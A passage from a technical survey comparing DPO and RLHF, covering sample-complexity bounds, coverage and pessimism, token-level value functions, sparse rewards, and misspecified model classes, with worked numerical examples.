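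For example, let $R_{\max}=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $Q=10$, and set the logarithm to 10. Ignoring constants, each batch needs about 27,000 pairs at $\varepsilon=0.01$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the first batch still needs about 27,000 pairs, but the second needs about 270,000.

The theorem relies on several conditions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward class contains the true reward.
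- Rewards are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping the reward model's output.
- Both reward fits and both policy optimizations are exact.
- The reference policy covers every response well enough to keep $Q$ finite.
- Annotators label the second batch after the first round of training.

A second version of the result requires coverage only of policies within a KL distance of $2R_{\max}/\beta$ from the reference, as in the analysis of Song and colleagues. In that version, the coverage number multiplies the whole sample size.

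Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound for all methods. For small enough $\varepsilon$ and $\beta<1/4$, some problem with preference labels requires at least order

$$\min\Big(\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\,\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\log\mathcal N$$

samples. With $\log\mathcal N$ in the role of $d$, these are the two rates of Nika and colleagues solved for the number of pairs. The first is smaller when $\varepsilon<\beta$, so the KL penalty saves labels only if the target gap is smaller than the temperature. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the two expressions are 10,000 and one million before the logarithm.

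### Fast rates from a fixed dataset

The later pessimistic method of Zhao, Ji and colleagues, discussed earlier, obtains order $1/\varepsilon$ without a second batch, using data that need to cover only the optimal policy. Their proof bounds the regularized gap by $1/\beta$ times the average squared reward error under some intermediate policy, which is optimal for a mixture of the true and estimated rewards. Underestimating rewards helps because, with an ordinary estimate, this policy could favor responses that the data cover poorly.

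If the estimate never exceeds the true reward, however, giving the estimate more weight in the mixture lowers the probability of the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest under the optimal policy, so the data only need to cover that policy.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that RLHF can reach a sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon$ under single-policy coverage, even without pessimism. They compute the optimal regularized policy directly from the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward. With matching linear features, this is also DPO's policy, so the difference between the methods again disappears.

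Their argument uses the earlier limit on density ratios. With rewards between 0 and 1, no candidate optimal policy makes a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, so the coverage coefficient is finite if the data come from the reference policy. But this limit is loose, and it appears as a factor in one of their online bounds, for preferences that need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pessimism may therefore reduce the number of labels needed even where it does not change the rate. In their simulations, the plain estimate performed about as well as the more elaborate methods.

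*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon$ for a penalty that swaps the arguments of the KL divergence. With this penalty, the optimal policy is no longer proportional to the reference policy times an exponential of the reward, so DPO would need a different loss to target it.

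### What still separates the methods

RLHF's second stage can use prompts that nobody has labeled. In the exact linear setting, these prompts make no difference because the fitted reward already determines the policy on every prompt. With a neural network, they let developers train the policy directly on more of the prompts it will receive, whereas DPO has to generalize from the labeled ones.

RLHF can also generate new responses and score them with the reward model. The scores can show where the current policy earns a low estimated reward, but they add no information about human preferences. Annotators label the second batch of Zhao, Ye and colleagues, so it does add this information.

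A developer who wants a different temperature can keep the reward model and rerun only RLHF's second stage. Log-linear DPO allows the same change without any training. To move from $\beta$ to $\beta'$, one replaces $\hat\theta$ with

$$\theta_0+\frac{\beta}{\beta'}(\hat\theta-\theta_0).$$

In the three-response example, halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 changes $(1.7,0.3,-2)$ to $(3.4,0.6,-4)$ and raises the probability of $a$ from 79% to 94%. Making the same change to a language model would require renormalizing over all possible responses, which is impractical, so a developer would normally train the model again.

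The second stage also adds an optimization error. Nika and colleagues show that this error is at most of order $e^{-(t-1)}/\beta$ after $t$ steps of a version of natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each gradient step using the features. They assume that the feature vectors of all possible responses to all sampled prompts are linearly independent. With $n$ different prompts and $Y$ possible responses to each, this requires at least $nY$ features. The statistical term $d_P/(\beta n)$ is then at least $Y/\beta$, so the optimization theorem applies only where DPO's statistical bound is uninformative.

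### When the plain estimate fails

Because RLHF has a separate reward model, developers can subtract an uncertainty margin from the model's output before optimizing the policy. DPO needs a modified loss or several policies to do something similar. Zhu and colleagues show how much such a margin can matter when the goal is to maximize reward without a KL penalty.

"Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons" constructs a linear problem with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward has an expected reward gap to the best policy of at least 0.1, for any number $n$ of labeled pairs. The paper also gives a pessimistic method, which considers every reward parameter that is plausible given the labels and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. On the same problem, this method has a gap of order $n^{-1/2}$.

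A version of the example with two features shows how this happens:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | $(1,1)$ | $-0.9$ |
| $y_2$ | $(1,0)$ | $-1$ |
| $y_3$ | $(0,0)$ | $0$ |
| $y_4$ | $(0,1)$ | $0.1$ |

The true parameter is $(-1,0.1)$. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_2$, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between $y_2$ and $y_3$, provides information about the parameter's first coordinate.

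Although $y_2$ is much worse than $y_3$, it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood sets the first parameter to the largest value allowed. The plain estimate then ranks $y_1$ or $y_2$ first, and both have rewards at least 1.0 lower than $y_4$. More comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ cannot correct this mistake, so the expected gap remains at least 0.27.

A KL penalty does not prevent this failure. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, $\beta=0.1$, and the estimate is $(1,0.1)$. RLHF and DPO both choose $y_1$ 73% of the time and $y_2$ almost all the rest of the time, so the average reward is $-0.93$.

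The pessimistic method avoids $y_1$ and $y_2$ because their rewards depend on the uncertain first parameter. $y_3$ has zero reward under every parameter. The reward of $y_4$ equals the second parameter, which the data determine with a standard error of about $2/\sqrt n$. With a margin of two standard errors, the method typically chooses $y_4$ once there are more than about 1,600 pairs. With fewer pairs it usually chooses $y_3$, which loses only 0.1 in reward.

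## Comparison with RLHF when the reward is simpler than the policy

DPO and RLHF learn the same policy when they share linear features. In a language model, however, the policy can be harder to learn than the reward. A reward model only has to score the finished response, but the policy generates one token at a time and must also account for how the response is likely to continue after each one.

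### The value function inside the policy

Write $y_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of a response. Shi and colleagues restate a known result about the optimal policy's choice of the next token:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{q^*(x,y_{\le t})/\beta}.$$

If $y_t$ ends the response, $q^*$ is the reward. Otherwise it depends on the next token $s$:

$$q^*(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^{q^*(x,y_{\le t},s)/\beta}.$$

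This is a value function. It averages over the ways the reference policy might continue, giving extra weight to continuations with a high reward.

Suppose a response has two words, and its reward is 1 if the second word is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference policy starts with $A$ or $B$ equally often. It then picks the correct second word 90% of the time after $A$ and 10% of the time after $B$. With $\beta=0.5$, $q^*$ is 0.95 for $A$ and 0.25 for $B$, so the optimal policy starts with $A$ 80% of the time. The policy must account for the first word, which a reward model can ignore. A different reference policy would also change $q^*$ without changing the reward.

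### A two-token task

Shi and colleagues turn this difference into a theorem about sample size. In their task, a response consists of tokens $a$ and $b$ with feature vectors $\psi(a)$ and $\psi(a,b)$, each of length $d$. The reward is

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,\big[s^\top\psi(a)+\psi(a,b)_1\big],$$

where $\psi(a,b)_1$ is the first entry of $\psi(a,b)$. The vector $s$ is sparse, with only $k$ nonzero entries. The features of the second token contain a dense vector $w$:

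$$\psi(a,b)_1=\psi(b)_1+w^\top\psi(a).$$

In the theorem, both learners start with the correct parameter for the second token, so they only need to learn the first token's parameter. For the reward model, that parameter is $s$, because the features already supply $w^\top\psi(a)$.

In the policy, however, $w^\top\psi(a)$ cancels when the second token's probabilities are normalized, because it is the same for every second token $b$. The first token's probabilities must therefore include this term, so their parameter is the dense vector $s+w$.

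Annotators compare responses that repeat a single token, such as $aa$ and $a'a'$. In the theorem, error means the mean squared error of the predicted reward differences on the $n$ collected pairs. The table gives the rates at $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, ignoring constants.

| Learner | Order of the squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with at most $k$ nonzero parameters, upper bound | $k\log d/n$ | 0.00007 |
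| Reward model with an $\ell_1$ penalty, upper bound | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.0083 |
| DPO, lower bound | $d/n$ | 0.0010 |

The first method searches for the best set of $k$ features, which is impractical here because there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ such sets. The $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the parameters' absolute values, makes the problem convex and easy to solve, but its bound is eight times as large as the lower bound for DPO.

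The $\ell_1$ bound is smaller than $d/n$ only when $n$ is below $d^2/(k\log d)$, or about 14,500 pairs in the example. But the lower bound requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, because the task's data covariance has eigenvalues of order $1/d$. The gap that Shi and colleagues prove therefore depends on the impractical search, whatever the value of $n$.

### A better bound for the practical estimator

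Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove the $\ell_1$ bound in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. They also prove a faster rate of $k\log d/n$ for the same type of estimator. The faster rate requires $v^\top\hat\Sigma v\ge\frac12\|v\|^2$ for all vectors $v$ that are close to sparse, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the data covariance. Eigenvalues of order $1/d$ violate this condition.

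However, the violation comes only from the choice of units. Multiplying every feature by a constant times $\sqrt d$ and dividing every parameter by the same number leaves all rewards unchanged but raises the eigenvalues to order 1, so the condition can hold. In the original units, this is equivalent to reducing the $\ell_1$ penalty by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. The practical estimator should then also reach order $k\log d/n$, so the gap no longer depends on the impractical search.

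The constants still matter at realistic sizes. When the largest possible log-odds are 1, the constant in Yao and colleagues' bound for the exhaustive search is about 1,300. The bound in the example is then about 0.06 at 95% confidence, whereas ordinary maximum likelihood has a typical error of about 0.004 when choices are near even. The bound therefore does not guarantee that sparse estimators have an advantage here, although their actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

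### Who knows the dense vector?

Shi and colleagues state that their lower bound holds for any estimator of the DPO model, but RLHF is a counterexample if the features are known. RLHF's second stage turns an estimate $\hat s$ into a policy with first-token parameter $\hat s+w$. This policy's implicit reward has the same error as the reward model, and that error can be of order $k\log d/n$.

The two results are compatible only because they make different assumptions about $w$. The reward learner knows $w$ through the features, while the lower bound takes the worst case over all values of $s+w$, which treats $w$ as unknown. A policy learner could match the reward learner's rate by computing $w$ from the features and the reference policy and requiring $\theta-w$ to be sparse.

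The theorem thus shows that ordinary DPO needs more labels because it does not use the knowledge that the reward is simple. It does not show that every method of learning a policy directly needs more labels. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are tailored to the task, and their theorem does not directly extend to responses of three or more tokens.

They also compare the resulting policies. With the exhaustive search, RLHF's regularized gap is at most of order $\sqrt{dk\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d^2/n$. In the example, these bounds are 0.26 and 1. At 100 million pairs they are 0.026 and 0.010, so they no longer show that RLHF does better. The bounds cross at about 14 million pairs, probably because the RLHF bound is loose. As in the comparison with matching features, that bound is linear in the reward error, so it doesn't capture the faster rate that the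 KL penalty allows.

### Are real rewards sparse?

Yao and colleagues trained reward models on the 2,048 frozen features of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. An $\ell_1$ penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3%. On one dataset, the share of nonzero parameters was about 4.5% with 800 pairs and 7.5% with 3,200.

These shares are weak evidence about the true reward. An $\ell_1$ penalty produces zeros by design, and the penalty in this experiment shrank as the dataset grew, which can explain why more parameters became nonzero. Even if 7.5% is correct, $k\log d$ is about 1,170, more than half of $d=2{,}048$. But the sharper rate $k\log(d/k)/n$, which Yao and colleagues prove is the best possible, would suggest a fivefold improvement.

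Shi and colleagues tested the sample-size claim on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They used between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. For each size, they trained one copy with DPO and another as a reward model, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. All models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

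This supports the practical claim that reward models need fewer pairs, but it does not test the theorem. GPT-2-large has 1,280 last-layer features, so $d^2$ is about 1.6 million, far more than 9,000. The experiment did not measure sparsity either. The two learners also compute their rewards differently, one with a new linear layer and the other by summing log-probabilities over tokens, and this difference alone could affect how well they generalize.

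### Unlimited data, limited models

With unlimited data and exact training, sampling error disappears, but a model class may still be too small to contain its target. Shi and colleagues compare the regularized objective $J$ that each method reaches:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Both methods are optimal | DPO is optimal, RLHF may be worse |
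| **Policy class does not** | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, DPO may do worse | Either may win |

When the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class is too small to contain the optimal policy, RLHF learns the true reward and then maximizes $J$ over the policies in the class. DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the preference labels, which may not be the one with the highest $J$. Online DPO does not always fix this, even with a sampling method designed to make its gradient resemble that of $J$.

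If both classes are too small but represent the same reward differences, the two methods again return the same policy, and online DPO can beat both. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, three responses have rewards 12, $-12$ and 0. The reference policy is uniform, $\beta=1$, and the available policies have probabilities proportional to $(e^{x},e^{x/2},1)$ with $x$ between $-4$ and 4. Any policy that favors the best response over the worst must also favor the worst over the middle one.

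Offline DPO weights all three comparisons equally and settles at $x=1.5$, where $J=3.6$. Online DPO generates the middle response less often as it improves, so the comparison it gets wrong carries less weight. It ends at $x=4$, where $J=8.3$.

In experiments with GPT-2 (see the table), RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO won when RLHF used a reward model with only the last block and output layer trainable. With both restrictions, RLHF also did worse than online DPO, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model.

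### When DPO lowers the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can produce a policy worse than the reference policy when the policy class is too small. Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the available policies have probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta,e^{-\theta},1)$. The implicit rewards are therefore $(\beta\theta,-\beta\theta,0)$, up to an additive constant shared by all three responses.

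If nearly all pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO fits their reward difference of 1 by setting $\beta\theta=1$. This raises the probability of the first response but lowers that of the second, which is the best. The table uses $\beta=1$ and unlimited Bradley-Terry labels.

| Policy | $\theta$ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
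| DPO, nearly all pairs first–third | 1.0 | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | $-0.43$ | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs first–second | $-0.5$ | 51% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | $-1.0$ | 66% | 2.42 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO does worse than the reference policy once pairs of the first and third responses make up more than about 65% of the data. Gopalan and colleagues assume a large $\beta$ in their general analysis, but this example holds for any $\beta$ because the policies are log-linear. DPO fails here even though the reference policy covers all three responses well.

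RLHF has an advantage here only if its reward model has a separate value for each response and learns the best response's reward from the rare pairs that include it. With unlimited data there are enough of these pairs, but with a finite dataset RLHF could also get this reward wrong.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy class cannot represent. A constraint keeps them from changing the policy that RLHF would produce, at least for policies close to the reference.

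In practice, AuxDPO enforces the constraint on the training responses through a penalty. When the model has far more parameters than there are responses, the constraint will usually allow only zeros, which would reduce AuxDPO to DPO. Any difference in training must then come from violating the constraint slightly, so the theory does not fully explain the method's results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on UltraFeedback answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro knowledge test questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO. The main experiments compare AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants but not with RLHF.

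### When the reward class is too small

The opposite case, in which RLHF uses a reward class that is too simple, appears in the bounds of Nika and colleagues. Suppose the best linear reward differs from the true reward by at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ on every response. Their bound on RLHF's regularized gap then grows by $2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$, which no amount of data removes. For DPO, the extra term is

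$$\min\big\{2\epsilon_{\mathrm{app}},\;O\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)\big)\big\},$$

where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO can make this term vanish by choosing $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, provided the KL divergence stays bounded.

The divergence can grow without bound as $\beta$ shrinks, because the optimal policy becomes more extreme. This happens with the policy class from the previous example if the third response has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. No available policy chooses the third response more than a third of the time, so the uniform policy is the best of them. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 then raises the product $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ from 0.56 to 0.66.

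Nika and colleagues also assume at the outset that the optimal policy is log-linear. The KL divergence is then zero at every such $\beta$, so DPO has no extra error. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result that DPO outperforms RLHF when only the reward class is too small.

### Does equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods can differ even without any limit on the model classes. Let $\delta_\pi=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ measure how strongly a policy favors the response that people prefer, and let $\Delta r^*>0$ be the true reward difference. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every pair satisfies

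$$\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}>-\frac{\Delta r^*}{\beta}.$$

When this condition fails, the reference policy favors the worse response so strongly that RLHF's optimal policy favors it too.

The claimed difference disappears under Bradley-Terry labels with unlimited data. Suppose $\Delta r^*=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=-3$, so the condition fails. RLHF's optimal policy has $\delta=-3+2=-1$. DPO trains on labels that favor the better response 73% of the time. Its expected loss is smallest when the predicted log-odds are 1, whatever the sign of $\delta$, so $0.5(\delta+3)=1$ and again $\delta=-1$.

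DPO behaves differently if every pair has a single label and the policy can fit them all. The data are then separable, so $\delta$ grows without limit instead of stopping at $-1$. But this also happens when $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=0$ and the condition holds, and a flexible reward model fitted to the same labels diverges too.

Yang and colleagues further argue that weak gradients can leave DPO stuck at a negative $\delta$. The gradient for a labeled pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta}-\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}))$. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training for any reference policy, and in the example it is still 0.18 when $\delta$ reaches zero. With Bradley-Terry labels, training stops at $\delta=-1$ because the gradients from labels in the two directions cancel there.

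They are right that a poor reference policy can leave the trained model favoring responses that people like less. The KL penalty causes this in both DPO and RLHF. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 would move the optimum to $\delta=1$ for both methods. Their method, constrained preference optimization, adds a constraint that favors the preferred response, so it has a different goal from the standard regularized objective.

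### Easy to judge, hard to generate

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF often beats offline methods such as DPO, even though a reward model adds no information about people's preferences beyond the labels. They first show that the equivalence for shared linear features also holds for other matching reward and policy classes, if training is exact and the policy class contains the required optimal policies.

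Their explanation is a generation-verification gap: for many tasks, judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. Labels may then be enough to learn a simple reward but not a complicated policy. RLHF's second stage computes the policy from the reward, which restricts the search to policies optimal for some simple reward. The two-token task fits this account because RLHF computes the dense vector $w$ rather than learning it from labels.

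Developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so the class of reward models is no smaller than the class of policies. The hypothesis therefore holds only if training finds simple rewards more easily than complicated policies within equally large classes. Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments on summarization with Pythia models, using the same optimizer for online and offline training. They report evidence against explanations that rely only on better regularization, computational benefits of sampling from the current policy, or more varied data for the reward model, but they do not rule out that these factors contribute.

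Other comparisons have mixed results. Shi and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues, who found that DPO learned rewards less well than RLHF on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and Ivison and colleagues, who found that RLHF with a good reward model beat DPO. But DPO outperformed RLHF in an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues. Shi and colleagues attribute this result to a weak reward model. The results for hybrid preference optimization, described earlier, suggest that poor coverage also explains part of DPO's disadvantage.

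Varying response length could separate these explanations. For one-token responses, $q^*$ equals the reward, so the policy has no value function to learn. If the need to learn a value function is the main reason for RLHF's advantage, that advantage should be small for one-token responses and grow with length, provided coverage and the difficulty of the reward stay the same.
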